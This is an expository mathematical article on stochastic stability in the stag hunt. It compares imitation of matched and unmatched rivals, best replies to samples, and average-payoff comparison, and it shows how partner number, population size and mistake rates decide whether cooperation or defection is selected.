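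In other models the size of the population does change the selected state. In *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski study hunters who meet in groups of three. A stag is worth 6 and requires all three hunters, and a hare is worth 1. Players who revise adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff across the population. In a population of only three hunters, it takes three mistakes to get from all-D to all-C and one to get back, so all-D is stable. In sufficiently large populations all-C is stable. The results differ because a lone defector among three hunters ruins the stag hunt for all the cooperators, whereas in a large population it ruins only one group's hunt and barely lowers the cooperators' average payoff. In Hauert and Miękisz's model, one cooperator's bad luck is enough for its rival to win, no matter how well the other cooperators do.

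### Comparison with an infinite population

Under the replicator equation, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at x* = a, but this assumes that the two players who compare payoffs have not played each other. Hauert and Miękisz recalculate it for matched rivals. When a cooperator compares itself with a defector, one of its k partners is that defector, who contributes nothing. The other k − 1 partners are random members of the population, and a share x of them cooperate. The cooperator earns (k − 1)x on average and the defector earns ka, so the two do equally well at

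x*ₖ = ka/(k − 1).

The boundary is higher than a by a/(k − 1), so the basin of all-D is larger by the same amount. With four partners and a = 0.3, cooperation spreads only if more than 40 percent of the population cooperates, rather than 30 percent. At a = 0.6 the boundary rises from 60 to 80 percent. It reaches 100 percent at a = 1 − 1/k, where the basin of all-C disappears. Cooperators in a finite population lose the ability to spread without error at the same hare value. Both results occur because one of the cooperator's partners is always the rival.

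Cooperation has the larger basin if x*ₖ is below 1/2, which means a < (k − 1)/(2k). Hauert and Miękisz use this as the condition for risk dominance with matched rivals. For odd k, the threshold (k − 1)/(2k) is also the cutoff for stochastic stability. For even k, it is the midpoint of the tied range. With four partners, for example, it is 3/8, halfway between 1/4 and 1/2.

The agreement is surprisingly close, given that the two calculations reach (k − 1)/(2k) in different ways. The cooperator is at a disadvantage in the infinite population because its rival is among its partners, and in the mistake count because creating the successful cooperator takes an extra mistake.

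The state with the larger basin under the ordinary replicator equation, which puts the boundary at x* = a, is therefore not always the one that lasts. With three partners and a = 0.4, all-C has 60 percent of the range under that equation, and cooperating is risk-dominant in the two-player game. Yet leaving all-D takes three mistakes and leaving all-C takes two, so all-D is the only stable state. The boundary for matched rivals lies at 0.6, which leaves all-C only 40 percent of the range, so with that boundary the stable state does have the larger basin in this case.

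With an even number of partners, basin size can be a poor guide to stability even after this adjustment. With four partners and a = 0.3, all-C has a basin of 60 percent, but the counts are equal and both states are stable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* presents a class of coordination games in which all-D is stochastically stable exactly when defection is risk-dominant. Hauert and Miękisz introduce their theorem with a similar general statement, but their own tied range is an exception to it.

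### Does the published proof hold?

Hauert and Miękisz's proof in *Physical Review E* uses the same favourable matchings but assigns them the wrong probabilities. For a < (i − 1)/k, they claim that the number of cooperators rises from i to i + 1 with probability 1 − ε. The step is less likely than that, because the focal player and its model must use different strategies and the model must have drawn favourable partners.

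Consider 100 players with ten partners each and a = 0.35, which is in the region where all-C is the only stable state. A defector earns 3.5, so a cooperator must have at least four cooperating partners to win. Suppose there are five cooperators. One of them wins only if the other four are all among its partners. Given that one of its ten partners is the defecting rival, the probability that the remaining nine include all four is

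(9 × 8 × 7 × 6)/(98 × 97 × 96 × 95) ≈ 0.000035.

The probability that the round compares a cooperator with a defector is (5 × 95)/(100 × 99), or about 0.048. Multiplying the two probabilities shows that the number of cooperators rises in this way about once in 600,000 rounds. The corresponding step away from all-C, which requires seven defectors to be partners of the same cooperator, happens about once in 190 million rounds.

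The same objection applies to the claim that defectors spread with probability 1 − ε when a > 1 − i/k. The proof's other two claims are about groups that cannot spread even with the best possible matching. In those cases the resident strategy wins every comparison made without a mistake, so 1 − ε is correct once the focal player has met a rival with the other strategy.

The notation is also inconsistent. In the fraction (i − 1)/k, i is the number of cooperators, but in 1 − i/k it is the number of defectors, although the text treats it as the number of cooperators in both. If i were the number of cooperators in the second expression, a state with 98 cooperators out of 100 and four partners each would have the bound 1 − 98/4, which is negative. In the all-D part of the proof, the number of cooperators rises from i to i + 1 when a > (i − 1)/k, but cooperators lose every comparison under that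 condition, so their number should fall to i − 1.

None of these errors affects the theorem, because only the powers of ε determine which state is selected in the limit. A step that requires only a favourable matching adds no power of ε. Its probability may be tiny, like the one in 600,000 above, but it does not shrink with ε.

Leaving such steps out of the count is standard in the theory. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) proved a general theorem about Markov processes with small disturbances and used it to calculate which equilibrium players will follow almost all the time when mistakes are very rare. Mohammadi and colleagues assign each step a cost that measures how fast its probability vanishes as the noise does, and note that factors such as the chance of selecting a particular type of player do not affect it. When all mistakes are equally likely, a step's cost is the limit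 of log P/log ε, where P is the step's probability.

For a rare matching, the ratio log P/log ε approaches zero slowly as the mistake rate falls. For the step with probability 1 in 600,000, the ratio is about 1.9 at a mistake rate of one in a thousand, so the step is nearly as unlikely as two mistakes. At a mistake rate of 10⁻⁶⁰, the ratio is about 0.1. The limit is zero, which is the value used in the count. The theorem is correct, but with ten partners and a hundred players it describes mistake rates far too low to observe.

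*Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, by Miękisz, treats a simpler case in which players pair off and then all adopt the more successful strategy at once. Two mistaken cooperators are enough to convert a population of defectors if they are paired with each other. With n players, this pairing has probability 1/(n − 1), so the probability of leaving all-D is at least ε²/(n − 1). In a population of 100, the need for this pairing makes the transition 99 times less likely than the two mistakes alone, but the power of ε is still two.

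The argument requires every relevant matching to be possible, but the matchings need not be equally likely. Kamiński and colleagues observe that their results would not change qualitatively if players were more likely to meet others who use the same strategy, provided every matching still had a positive probability. The same applies to the stag hunt with k partners. If cooperators were ten times as likely to meet each other as by chance, all-C would be easier to reach at any given mistake rate, but both mistake counts and both cutoffs would stay the same. A fixed network could change them, because some of the matchings that the counts rely on might never occur.

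### What happens exactly at a cutoff

Hauert and Miękisz include the endpoints in the tied range, writing that for k = 4 both states are stable when 1/4 ≤ a ≤ 1/2. At the endpoints, 4a is a whole number, so a cooperator and a defector can earn the same, and the counts must allow for equal payoffs.

At a = 1/4, a defector earns 1. Two cooperators who are partners also earn 1 each, as does a cooperator with three defecting partners. If players who see a tie keep their strategy unless they make a mistake, leaving all-D therefore takes three mistakes and leaving all-C takes four. If they toss a coin in a tie instead, leaving all-D takes two mistakes and leaving all-C takes three. All-C is the only stable state under either rule.

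At a = 1/2 the counts are four and three if ties change nothing, and three and two if players toss a coin. The tie rule helps or hinders both strategies equally, so the difference between the counts stays the same. All-D is the only stable state in both cases, so the tied range for even k excludes its endpoints.

For odd k, all-cooperate and all-defect tie at the cutoff hare value. With three partners and a = 1/3, moving from either state to the other takes three mistakes if players keep their current action when payoffs tie, and two if they toss a coin. Both states are stable at exactly that hare value, but an arbitrarily small change in it selects one of them.

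## What happens between the two thresholds, and does it matter whether rivals have met?

When each player has an even number of partners, both uniform states are stochastically stable for hare values between 1/2 − 1/k and 1/2. This means only that each state keeps a positive share of the time, so the split could be even, or the population could cooperate 99 percent of the time. The split depends on whom the players copy. If they copy only people they have just hunted with, it is exactly even. If they can copy anyone, all but the smallest populations cooperate nearly all the time.

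### Matched rivals: an exactly even split

For a hare value a in the tied range, ka lies between k/2 − 1 and k/2, so a cooperator earns more than a defector if at least k/2 of its k partners cooperate. One partner is the defecting rival, which leaves k − 1 others. Because k − 1 is odd, the cooperator earns more than the defector exactly when most of these others cooperate. With four partners, two of the other three must cooperate, whether a hare is worth 0.26 or 0.49.

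These other partners are a random draw from the N − 2 players who are not part of the comparison. In the earlier example with five cooperators among 20 players, this pool holds four cooperators and 14 defectors, and the cooperator wins about 11 percent of the time. With 15 cooperators the pool holds 14 cooperators and four defectors, so the cooperator must win about 89 percent of the time. In general,

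r(z) = 1 − r(N − z).

Mistakes affect both strategies equally, so the number of cooperators rises from z exactly as often as it falls from N − z. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show what follows from this kind of symmetry. In a chain that moves one step at a time, the long-run traffic between neighbouring states must balance, which gives

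μ(z + 1)/μ(z) = up(z)/down(z + 1).

Multiplying these ratios from z to N − z pairs every upward step with an equally likely downward one, so μ(z) = μ(N − z). All-C and all-D therefore have the same probability for every population size and every mistake rate. That probability is slightly less than one half when the mistake rate is positive, because the population spends some time in mixed states, and it approaches one half as the mistake rate goes to zero.

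In Antal and colleagues' model, everyone plays everyone else, and the probability of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference. For the stag hunt, their condition for equal abundance holds at only one hare value, (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)). With k = N − 1 partners, this is (k − 1)/(2k), the midpoint of the tied range. In Hauert and Miękisz's model, players react only to who earned more, and a cooperator's payoff is always a whole number, so the symmetry holds across the entire range.

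This also explains why basin size was a poor predictor for four partners and a = 0.3, where the all-C basin covers 60 percent of the range but the population spends only half its time at all-C. With 45 percent cooperators in a large population, a cooperator earns 1.35 on average and a defecting rival earns 1.2, but the cooperator earns more in only about 43 percent of comparisons. Its average is high because it sometimes earns 2 or 3, and this copying rule ignores the size of the difference.

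Hauert and Miękisz simulated 100 players with four partners each and a mistake rate of 0.001. With matched rivals, the average share of cooperators was 1/2 for hare values between 1/4 and 1/2. This is only weak evidence for stochastic stability, because the symmetry gives an average of 1/2 at any mistake rate. A population that always stayed half cooperators and half defectors would have the same average, but its standard deviation would be 0, compared with 1/2 for a population that is always all cooperators or all defectors.

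### Rivals who may never have met

The assumption that rivals have met fits hunters who learn from the people they hunt with. Models of large, unstructured populations usually make a different assumption. In the model described in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024), the focal player and the player it may imitate are two random members of the population, and their payoffs are very unlikely to come from a game between them. Among 100 players with four partners each, the probability that two given players have met is 4/99, about 4 percent.

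When Hauert and Miękisz make the rivals unmatched in this way, the mistake counts in the tied range do not change, because those counts depend on the most favourable matching, which is still possible.

If rivals need not have met, only one mistake count changes. For hare values above 1 − 1/k, leaving all-D takes k + 1 mistakes instead of N, because a cooperator can have k cooperating partners when its rival is not among them. Leaving all-C still takes only one mistake, so all-D remains the only stable state. Hauert and Miękisz point out that the formal conditions for stability are therefore the same for matched and unmatched rivals.

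Their simulations nevertheless gave a different result. With unmatched rivals, and again with 100 players, four partners and a mistake rate of 0.001, the population cooperated for hare values up to 1/2 and defected above that, so the tie between 1/4 and 1/2 disappeared.

### Two partners are easier to find than three

To explain this, Hauert and Miękisz compare two steps, each of which needs a favourable matching but no mistake. Suppose three of 100 players cooperate. A cooperator beats a defector only if both other cooperators are among its four partners. The first is a partner with probability 4/99, and the second then takes one of the three remaining places with probability 3/98. The probability that both are partners is therefore 12/9,702, or about 1 in 800.

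When three of the 100 players defect, a cooperator loses only if all three are among its partners, which has probability (4/99) × (3/98) × (2/97), or about 1 in 39,000. The step towards cooperation is thus more likely by a factor of (N − 3)/2, which is 48.5 for 100 players. In large populations, the step towards cooperation has probability of order 1/N², and the step towards defection has probability of order 1/N³. Hauert and Miękisz write that the step towards cooperation is more likely "by a factor of 1/N", which should be read as a factor of order N.

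This advantage is absent when rivals are matched. One of the three defectors is the rival, which is already among the cooperator's partners, so only two more are needed. Both steps then have probability (3/98) × (2/97), or about 1 in 1,600.

However, most of the advantage in the simulations must come from other steps on the path. At a mistake rate of 0.001, a defector who compares itself with one of three cooperators copies it by mistake about as often as because of a favourable matching. When there are three defectors instead, nearly all changes towards defection are mistakes. Counting mistaken copying as well as favourable matchings reduces these two steps' advantage from 48.5 to about 2, and spontaneous switches reduce it further.

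### The whole path for six players

The balance between neighbouring states gives the odds for the whole path. A spontaneous switch out of all-D is as likely as one out of all-C, so these two steps cancel, and

μ(all-C)/μ(all-D) = the product of up(z)/down(z) for z = 1, …, N − 1.

Each factor is the odds that the next change is towards cooperation. If mixed populations change only through copying, these odds are

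[r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε] / [(1 − r)(1 − ε) + rε].

Six players are enough to show the effect. In each round, every player is partnered with four of the other five and does not meet the fifth. Let a be between 1/4 and 1/2, so that a cooperator needs two cooperating partners to win.

| Cooperators | The other five, from a cooperator's view | Chance that the cooperator wins | Odds that the next change is towards all-C |
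|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cooperators, 5 defectors | 0 | ε/(1 − ε) |
| 2 | 1 cooperator, 4 defectors | 0 | ε/(1 − ε) |
| 3 | 2 cooperators, 3 defectors | 3/5 | 3/2 as ε → 0 |
| 4 | 3 cooperators, 2 defectors | 1 | (1 − ε)/ε |
| 5 | 4 cooperators, 1 defector | 1 | (1 − ε)/ε |

Only the middle row depends on chance. With three cooperators, each cooperator misses one of the other five players, who are two cooperators and three defectors. If it misses a defector, it meets both cooperators and earns 2, which is more than a defector's 4a. If it misses a cooperator, it earns 1, which is less than 4a. Three of the five players it might miss are defectors, so it earns more than a defector with probability 3/5.

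The first two rows cancel with the last two, so the odds of all-C to all-D are 3 to 2. As mistakes vanish, the population spends 60 percent of its time in all-C and 40 percent in all-D. Spontaneous switches in mixed populations would not change this limit, because they change the rows that need mistakes by the same factor on both sides.

When rivals are matched, the cooperator misses one of the other four players. Two of them cooperate and two defect, so it wins with probability 50 percent. The difference between 60 and 50 percent comes entirely from rounds in which the rivals have not met. In those rounds the cooperator missed its rival, a defector, so it always wins.

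### Larger populations

The same calculation works for any N. With z cooperators in the population, a cooperator's four partners are drawn at random from the other z − 1 cooperators and the N − z defectors, and r is the probability that at least two of the four are cooperators. For eight players, the odds r/(1 − r) at z = 3, 4 and 5 are 2/5, 22/13 and 31/4, and their product is about 5.25. For ten players, the odds at z = 3 to 7 are 1/5, 17/25, 9/5, 5 and 20, and their product is about 24.5.

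| Players | Odds of all-C to all-D as mistakes vanish | Share of time at all-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 5.25 to 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 24.5 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | about 133 to 1 | over 99% |

With five players, everyone meets everyone, so there are no unmatched rivals and the split is even. Each additional pair of players multiplies the odds by a larger factor than the previous pair did.

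With 100 players, the odds that the next change is towards cooperation are about 0.50 when there are 30 cooperators and about 11.2 when there are 70. The product of the odds for these mirror-image states is 5.7, whereas matched rivals would give exactly 1. The product is at least 4.6 for every such pair from 3 and 97 to 49 and 51. Together, these 47 products favour cooperation by more than 10³⁰ to 1. Steps in the middle, unlike those near the ends, are far more likely than mistakes at a rate of 0.001, so they also explain the simulated result.

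Cooperation gains this advantage from evenly split partner groups. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting partners earns 2, which is more than a defector earns when a is below 1/2. These groups then count as wins, so a cooperator wins 11 out of 16 comparisons when half of a large population cooperates, and cooperation tends to spread once about 39 percent of players cooperate. When a is slightly above 1/2, the same groups count as losses, and the tipping point rises to about 61 percent. This is why the simulations with unmatched rivals switch at 1/2, even though neither mistake count changes at 1/4 in a way that would favour cooperation alone.

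### An odd number of partners

Three partners cannot divide evenly. For hare values between 1/3 and 2/3, a defector earns between 1 and 2, so a cooperator wins when at least two of its three partners cooperate and loses when at least two defect. The rule treats the two strategies alike, but the pool from which the partners come does not. A cooperator is not its own partner, so it draws from z − 1 cooperators and N − z defectors. The mirror image of a state with z cooperators is then the state with N + 1 − z:

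r(z) = 1 − r(N + 1 − z).

The odds at 2 cooperators cancel with those at N − 1, the odds at 3 with those at N − 2, and so on. Only the odds at a single cooperator are left over. A lone cooperator has no cooperating partners and always earns less than its rival, so the number of cooperators can rise only by mistake. Hence

μ(all-C)/μ(all-D) = ε/(1 − ε)

for every N. With six players, the five factors are ε/(1 − ε) twice, then 3/7 and 7/3, and finally (1 − ε)/ε. At a mistake rate of 0.001, the population is at all-D 999 times as often as at all-C. If players also switch spontaneously in mixed populations, the ratio for very small ε is about ε(N + 1)/2 instead, which still goes to zero.

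Antal and colleagues trace a similar handicap in their model to the same cause. If players could also play against themselves, the model's condition for cooperation to be more common would become a < 1/2, the ordinary condition for risk dominance. In the game with three partners, letting cooperators draw themselves as partners would make the odds even.

The result for three partners includes hare values below 1/2, where cooperation is risk-dominant. With three unmatched partners and a = 0.4, for example, the population ends up defecting. Hauert and Miękisz state in the caption to their simulations that with unmatched rivals the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable. This does not hold for every k, though it fits the four partners they simulated, at least as a description of where the population spends its time.

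The rule that they give for general k in their text is more accurate. At a low, fixed mistake rate and in a large enough population, it assigns almost all the time to all-C if

a < min over i = 1, …, k of max{(i − 1)/k, 1 − i/k},

and to all-D otherwise. The bound is 1/2 for even k and (k − 1)/(2k) for odd k. In large populations with rare mistakes, the outcomes just below a = 1/2 are therefore as follows.

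| Partners k | Hare value | Matched rivals | Unmatched rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1/2 | even split | all-C |
| 3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | all-D | all-D |
| 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | even split | all-C |
| 5 | 2/5 to 1/2 | all-D | all-D |
| 6 | 1/3 to 1/2 | even split | all-C |

For a hare worth 0.45 and unmatched rivals, a population whose players each have one to ten partners cooperates if that number is even and defects if it is odd. With eleven or more partners, it always cooperates. Real hunters' habits are unlikely to depend on whether they have eight partners or nine. The pattern arises because every player has exactly k partners and any lead in payoff, however small, decides the comparison. If the number of partners varied from round to round, some cooperators would have an even number and others an odd number, and the alternation would probably weaken.

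Hauert and Miękisz conclude from their wider study that cooperation does better when individuals avoid interacting with their competitors. In the stag hunt, whether rivals have interacted determines which state wins only in the tied range. With an odd number of partners, the same state wins either way, and only the margin changes. For example, among six players with three partners each and a hare value between 1/3 and 2/3, the frequency of all-C relative to all-D is one-fifth as high when rivals have interacted as when they have not.

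### What "both are stable" can mean

With four partners and a = 0.3, cooperation and defection are both stochastically stable for every population size, whether or not the rivals have met. When the rivals have met, defection holds 50 percent of the time. When they have not, it holds 40 percent of the time among six players, 4 percent among ten, and less than one part in 10³⁰ among 100. Stochastic stability requires only that this share be above zero.

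In other games too, a population can strongly favour one of two states that have equal counts. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, Miękisz describes players on a square grid who interact with their four neighbours and choose among three strategies, A, B and C. As mistakes vanish, the population spends half its time with everyone playing B and half with everyone playing C. But at any low, fixed mistake rate, almost everyone plays C if the population is large enough. When everyone plays C, a player is equally likely to deviate to A or B, whereas when everyone plays B, only a deviation to C is comparably likely. Uniform C therefore has more close variants, which together account for most of the probability in a large population. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games*, also by Miękisz, has examples in which a large enough population uses a stochastically stable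 strategy with arbitrarily small frequency at a low mistake rate.

On the grid, the even split holds as the mistake rate goes to zero and disappears only when the population is large relative to the mistake rate. In the stag hunt with unmatched rivals, the even split is absent even in that limit, because with six or more players, matchings that favour cooperation are more likely than those that favour defection.

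A simulation of 100 players with unmatched rivals could never confirm that all-D is stable at a = 0.3, because the population would practically never be in that state. This supports Hauert and Miękisz's warning that the limit is "fickle". The theorem and the simulation are both correct, but only the simulation shows what an observer would see. If the chain moves only one step up or down at a time, there is no need to choose between them, because multiplying the odds along the path gives the actual share of time spent in each state for any N. For six players, the calculation fits in a table with five rows.

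## What changes when players use averages or best replies instead of copying one rival?

When players copy one rival, a single lucky or unlucky cooperator can decide what the focal player does. Players could instead compare the average earnings of stag hunters and hare hunters, or choose whichever action would earn the most against the partners they expect. If everyone plays everyone, the cutoff is just below a hare value of 1/2 when players compare averages and at 1/2 when they use best replies. If players meet only one partner per round and then compare averages, a large enough population cooperates at every hare value below 1 as mistakes vanish. That last result depends on how rare mistakes are relative to population size and the number of matches.

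### Everyone plays everyone

In the model of Mailath and colleagues, each player meets every other player in every round, and the strategy with the higher average payoff gains players, apart from occasional mistakes. With z cooperators in a population of N, each cooperator meets z − 1 others, so stag earns an average of (z − 1)/(N − 1) per match and hare earns a. Cooperation therefore spreads if

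z > 1 + a(N − 1).

Chance no longer affects payoffs, so each mixed state leads to one end only, and the state with the larger basin takes more mistakes to leave. The basins are equally large when the boundary lies at N/2. Setting 1 + a(N − 1) equal to N/2 gives

a = (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)).

For an even number of players, all-C is the only stochastically stable state when the hare value is below this cutoff, and all-D is the only one when it is above. The cutoff is 9/19 (about 0.474) for twenty players and 49/99 (about 0.495) for a hundred.

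This is the formula for matched rivals with k = N − 1. The two models agree because all cooperators earn the same when everyone meets everyone, so one cooperator's payoff equals the average.

Mailath and colleagues' model is known for selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt it does so except when the hare value a falls in a narrow strip just below 1/2. With 100 players and a = 0.495, cooperation is risk-dominant, but the model selects defection because leaving all-D takes 51 mistakes and leaving all-C takes 50. With N players the strip has width 1/(2(N − 1)), so it matters only in small groups.

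When players use averages or best replies, the population needs many more mistakes to leave all-D or all-C than when players copy one rival. With 100 players and a = 0.4, it takes 41 mistakes to leave all-D and 60 to leave all-C, whereas with four matched partners three are enough to leave either state. Averaging over everyone removes the lucky matchings that let a few cooperators look successful, so mistakes have to move the population to the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

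### Best replies to a sample

In Young's model, known as adaptive play, players do not imitate each other. They take turns at the game, and each one looks at a sample of what others did recently and chooses the best reply to it, apart from occasional mistakes. If m of the k choices in the sample were stag, hunting stag against those k partners would earn m and hunting hare would earn ka, so the player hunts stag if m > ka.

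Starting from all-D, a player can see a reason to hunt stag only if the sample contains at least ⌊ka⌋ + 1 cooperators. Starting from all-C, a player can see a reason to hunt hare only if it contains at least k − ⌊ka⌋ defectors. The mistake counts are therefore

- ⌊ka⌋ + 1 for leaving all-D,
- k − ⌊ka⌋ for leaving all-C.

The counts are the same whether the sample comes from current partners or from memory, provided the memory is long enough to hold the mistakes.

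When players choose best replies, leaving all-C takes as many mistakes as when they copy a matched rival, but leaving all-D takes one fewer. An imitator switches to stag only after seeing somebody succeed at it, which takes three cooperators with four partners and a = 0.3. A player who chooses a best reply switches after meeting only two cooperators, because joining them would raise the player's own payoff. The third cooperator therefore switches by choice instead of by mistake.

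| Sample size or number of partners k | Changeover when copying one matched rival | Changeover under best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all-D at every a | tie at every a |
| 2 | tie from 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | tie from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 4 | tie from 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2/5 | tie from 2/5 to 3/5 |
| 10 | tie from 2/5 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 99 | 49/99 | tie from 49/99 to 50/99 |

Under best reply, odd samples rather than even ones produce the ties, and the changeover always centres on a = 1/2. This is because the rule "hunt stag if m > ka" stays the same if we swap the names of the two strategies and replace a with 1 − a. At a = 1/2, neither strategy can therefore have an advantage, whatever the population size or mistake rate.

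Imitation lacks this symmetry because it responds to what people actually earn. Subtracting a from both payoffs a player can get against a cooperator leaves stag earning 1 − a and hare earning 0. Best replies stay the same because the difference between the two payoffs has not changed. But at a = 1/2, each strategy now earns 1/2 against itself and 0 otherwise, so imitation treats the two alike. In the original game, only a stag hunter's payoff depends on the partner, so only stag hunters lose by being unable to partner themselves.

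When everyone plays everyone, best replies also differ from averages in whether players allow for the effect of their own switch on the population. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, calls allowing for it clever payoff evaluation. A defector who joins z cooperators would have z cooperating partners, while each of those cooperators had z − 1 before the switch. Clever players leave all-D after ⌊a(N − 1)⌋ + 1 mistakes. Players who look only at what cooperators now earn need one more mistake, which gives the threshold of Mailath and colleagues.

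### Small samples in large populations

Small samples can also remove one of the two stable outcomes from an infinite population. Oyama and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2015, which *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) sets out. Each player who revises draws k members of the population at random and plays a best reply to them. If P(x) is the probability that more than ka of them cooperate when the share of cooperators is x, then

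dx/dt = P(x) − x.

With two draws and a below 1/2, one cooperator in the sample is enough to make cooperation the best reply. The probability of choosing cooperation is then P(x) = 1 − (1 − x)², so dx/dt = x(1 − x) and cooperation grows from any positive share. With two draws and a above 1/2, both must cooperate, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x) and defection takes over from any mixed start. The replicator equation, by contrast, has a tipping point in both cases.

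With three draws and a between 1/3 and 2/3, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1). The tipping point returns and stays at 1/2 throughout that range, where the mistake counts tie at two each. With four draws and a between 1/4 and 1/2, cooperation spreads once more than about 23 percent of players cooperate.

Players can also learn by trying each action k times and keeping the one that earned more. In the stag hunt, this is the same as best-replying to a sample of k partners, because k trials of hare always earn ka, where a is the payoff to hare, and k trials of stag earn the number of partners who cooperate. After one trial of each action, a player picks stag with probability x, the current share of stag players, so the shares don't change on average. Both uniform outcomes can attract the population only with at least three trials. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025)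 analyses a related class of coordination games, in which players who try each action once can reach only one of the two uniform outcomes, and a second trial makes the other reachable for some payoffs.

So far players have cared only about expected payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues also let them care about risk, while keeping mistakes equally likely. They find that in large populations, sufficiently risk-seeking players select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse players select the one whose action has the better worst-case payoff, which in the stag hunt is hunting hare.

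Their measure of risk values a gamble by averaging e^{θπ} over its payoffs π instead of averaging π itself. If positive θ stands for a taste for risk, a player is indifferent between stag and hare when the share of cooperators is

x = (e^{θa} − 1)/(e^θ − 1).

The selected state changes when this share passes 1/2. For Skyrms's hare value of 0.75, that happens at θ ≈ 2.44, where the player values an even chance of 1 or nothing the same as a sure 0.75. Risk dominance is the special case in which the player values that gamble at 1/2.

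### One match per round

The result that departs most from risk dominance does not assume that players like risk. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) keeps the comparison of average payoffs but lets players pair off at random before they revise their strategies. In the simplest case, N is even and players pair off once per round. If p of the z cooperators meet defectors, the average payoff of stag is (z − p)/z, while the average payoff of hare is always a.

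Two mistakes are then enough to leave all-D, because the two cooperators may meet. If they do, stag averages 1 in that round, more than any hare player earns, and everyone who revises switches to stag.

Getting back is harder. The draw that most favours defection pairs each of the j defectors with a cooperator, which gives stag an average of (N − 2j)/(N − j). This is less than a only if

j > N(1 − a)/(2 − a).

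The number of mistakes needed to leave all-C grows with the population. With a hare worth a = 0.9, it is ten for 100 players and 91 for 1,000. Leaving all-D takes two mistakes however large the population is, so all-C is the only stochastically stable state once N exceeds 2(2 − a)/(1 − a), which is 7 for a = 0.6 and 22 for a = 0.9.

By contrast, when players with a single partner copy one rival, defection wins whenever hare is worth more than zero, whether or not the rivals have met. A single defector can ruin one cooperator's round, and that cooperator may then copy a defector.

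When players compare average payoffs, one cooperator's match with a defector matters little if there are many cooperators. In a population of 100 with one defector, the cooperator who meets the defector earns 0, but the other 98 earn 1, so stag still averages 98/99. When cooperators are rare, a single match between two of them can give stag a high average payoff.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, study players who copy the best earner they can see. If everyone can see everyone and players meet once per round, this rule favours cooperation even more. When any two cooperators meet, everyone copies them, because they earn 1, the highest possible payoff. The population can leave all-C only if at least half the players defect and every cooperator meets a defector.

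The following table gives the mistake counts for 100 players, first for leaving all-D and then for leaving all-C.

| How players choose | Hare value 0.4 | Hare value 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a matched rival, one partner | 100 and 1: all-D | 100 and 1: all-D |
| Copy a matched rival, four partners | 3 and 3: both | 4 and 2: all-D |
| Best reply to a sample of four | 2 and 3: all-C | 3 and 2: all-D |
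| Compare averages, everyone plays everyone | 41 and 60: all-C | 61 and 40: all-D |
| Compare averages, one match per round | 2 and 38: all-C | 2 and 29: all-C |

### Populations that are too small or too large

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result needs a population of a certain size. A lone defector among N − 1 cooperators lowers the average payoff of stag to (N − 2)/(N − 1). Miękisz points out that if this is less than a, one mistake is enough to leave all-C, and since leaving all-D still takes two, all-D is stable. The condition is

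N < (2 − a)/(1 − a).

For a = 0.9 this gives the earlier bound of 11. In a group of ten, one defector lowers the average payoff from stag to 8/9, just below 0.9. With 12 to 20 players, two mistakes are enough to move the population in either direction, so both states are stable. At a = 0.99, a population needs more than 100 members to keep one defector from making stag the worse choice. At a = 0.6 the bound is 3.5, so only a single pair of hunters falls below it. Miękisz's theorem for players who all revise at once gives all-C "for every n", but it needs the same lower bound on the population, because a lone defector lowers the average payoff from stag just as much there.

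The count of two mistakes also assumes that several players can revise in the same round. If only one can, the two cooperators who met become three, who cannot all meet each other and so have an average payoff of at most 2/3. When a is above 2/3, the next step therefore needs another mistake, as does every step from an odd number of cooperators z for which (z − 1)/z is less than a. For a = 0.9, the total is six mistakes instead of two. This total does not grow with N, so all-C is still the only stable state for N above 66.

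These results all hold as mistakes vanish. At a fixed mistake rate, defection returns in very large populations when a is above 1/2 and players revise one at a time. In a large population, the share of cooperators who meet another cooperator is close to x, the share of cooperators in the whole population. Stag then earns about x on average, as in the replicator equation, so defection has the larger basin.

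The lucky pairings that carried the smaller population to all-C are still possible, but they are too rare to matter. Suppose there are 100 players and a hare is worth 0.9. Two cooperators meet in one round out of 99. Four cooperators form two pairs in about one round out of 3,200, and ten form five pairs in about one round out of 8 million. At a mistake rate of one in a thousand, a mistake usually adds a fourth or fifth cooperator sooner than the right pairings occur, and selection removes most of those cooperators before the next one appears.

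In his lecture notes, Miękisz combines these results into one sequence for a low, fixed mistake rate and a > 1/2. As the population grows,

1. it spends almost all its time at all-D while N is below (2 − a)/(1 − a);
2. it spends almost all its time at all-C over a range of intermediate sizes;
3. it spends almost all its time in states where nearly everyone defects once N is very large.

The theorem does not cover the gaps between these ranges. The upper end of the range in which cooperation prevails grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. A very large population of hare hunters would therefore switch to hunting stag if its members made mistakes rarely enough.

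Defection returns only when players revise almost one at a time. In Miękisz's theorem, the probability τ that a given player revises in a round must be below ε/N³, so two players almost never revise together. Miękisz finds that if everybody revises at once, cooperation prevails at low mistake rates even in very large populations. This is because a single lucky round then converts the whole population to cooperation, whereas one-at-a-time revision needs a long run of lucky rounds.

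### When the order of the limits matters

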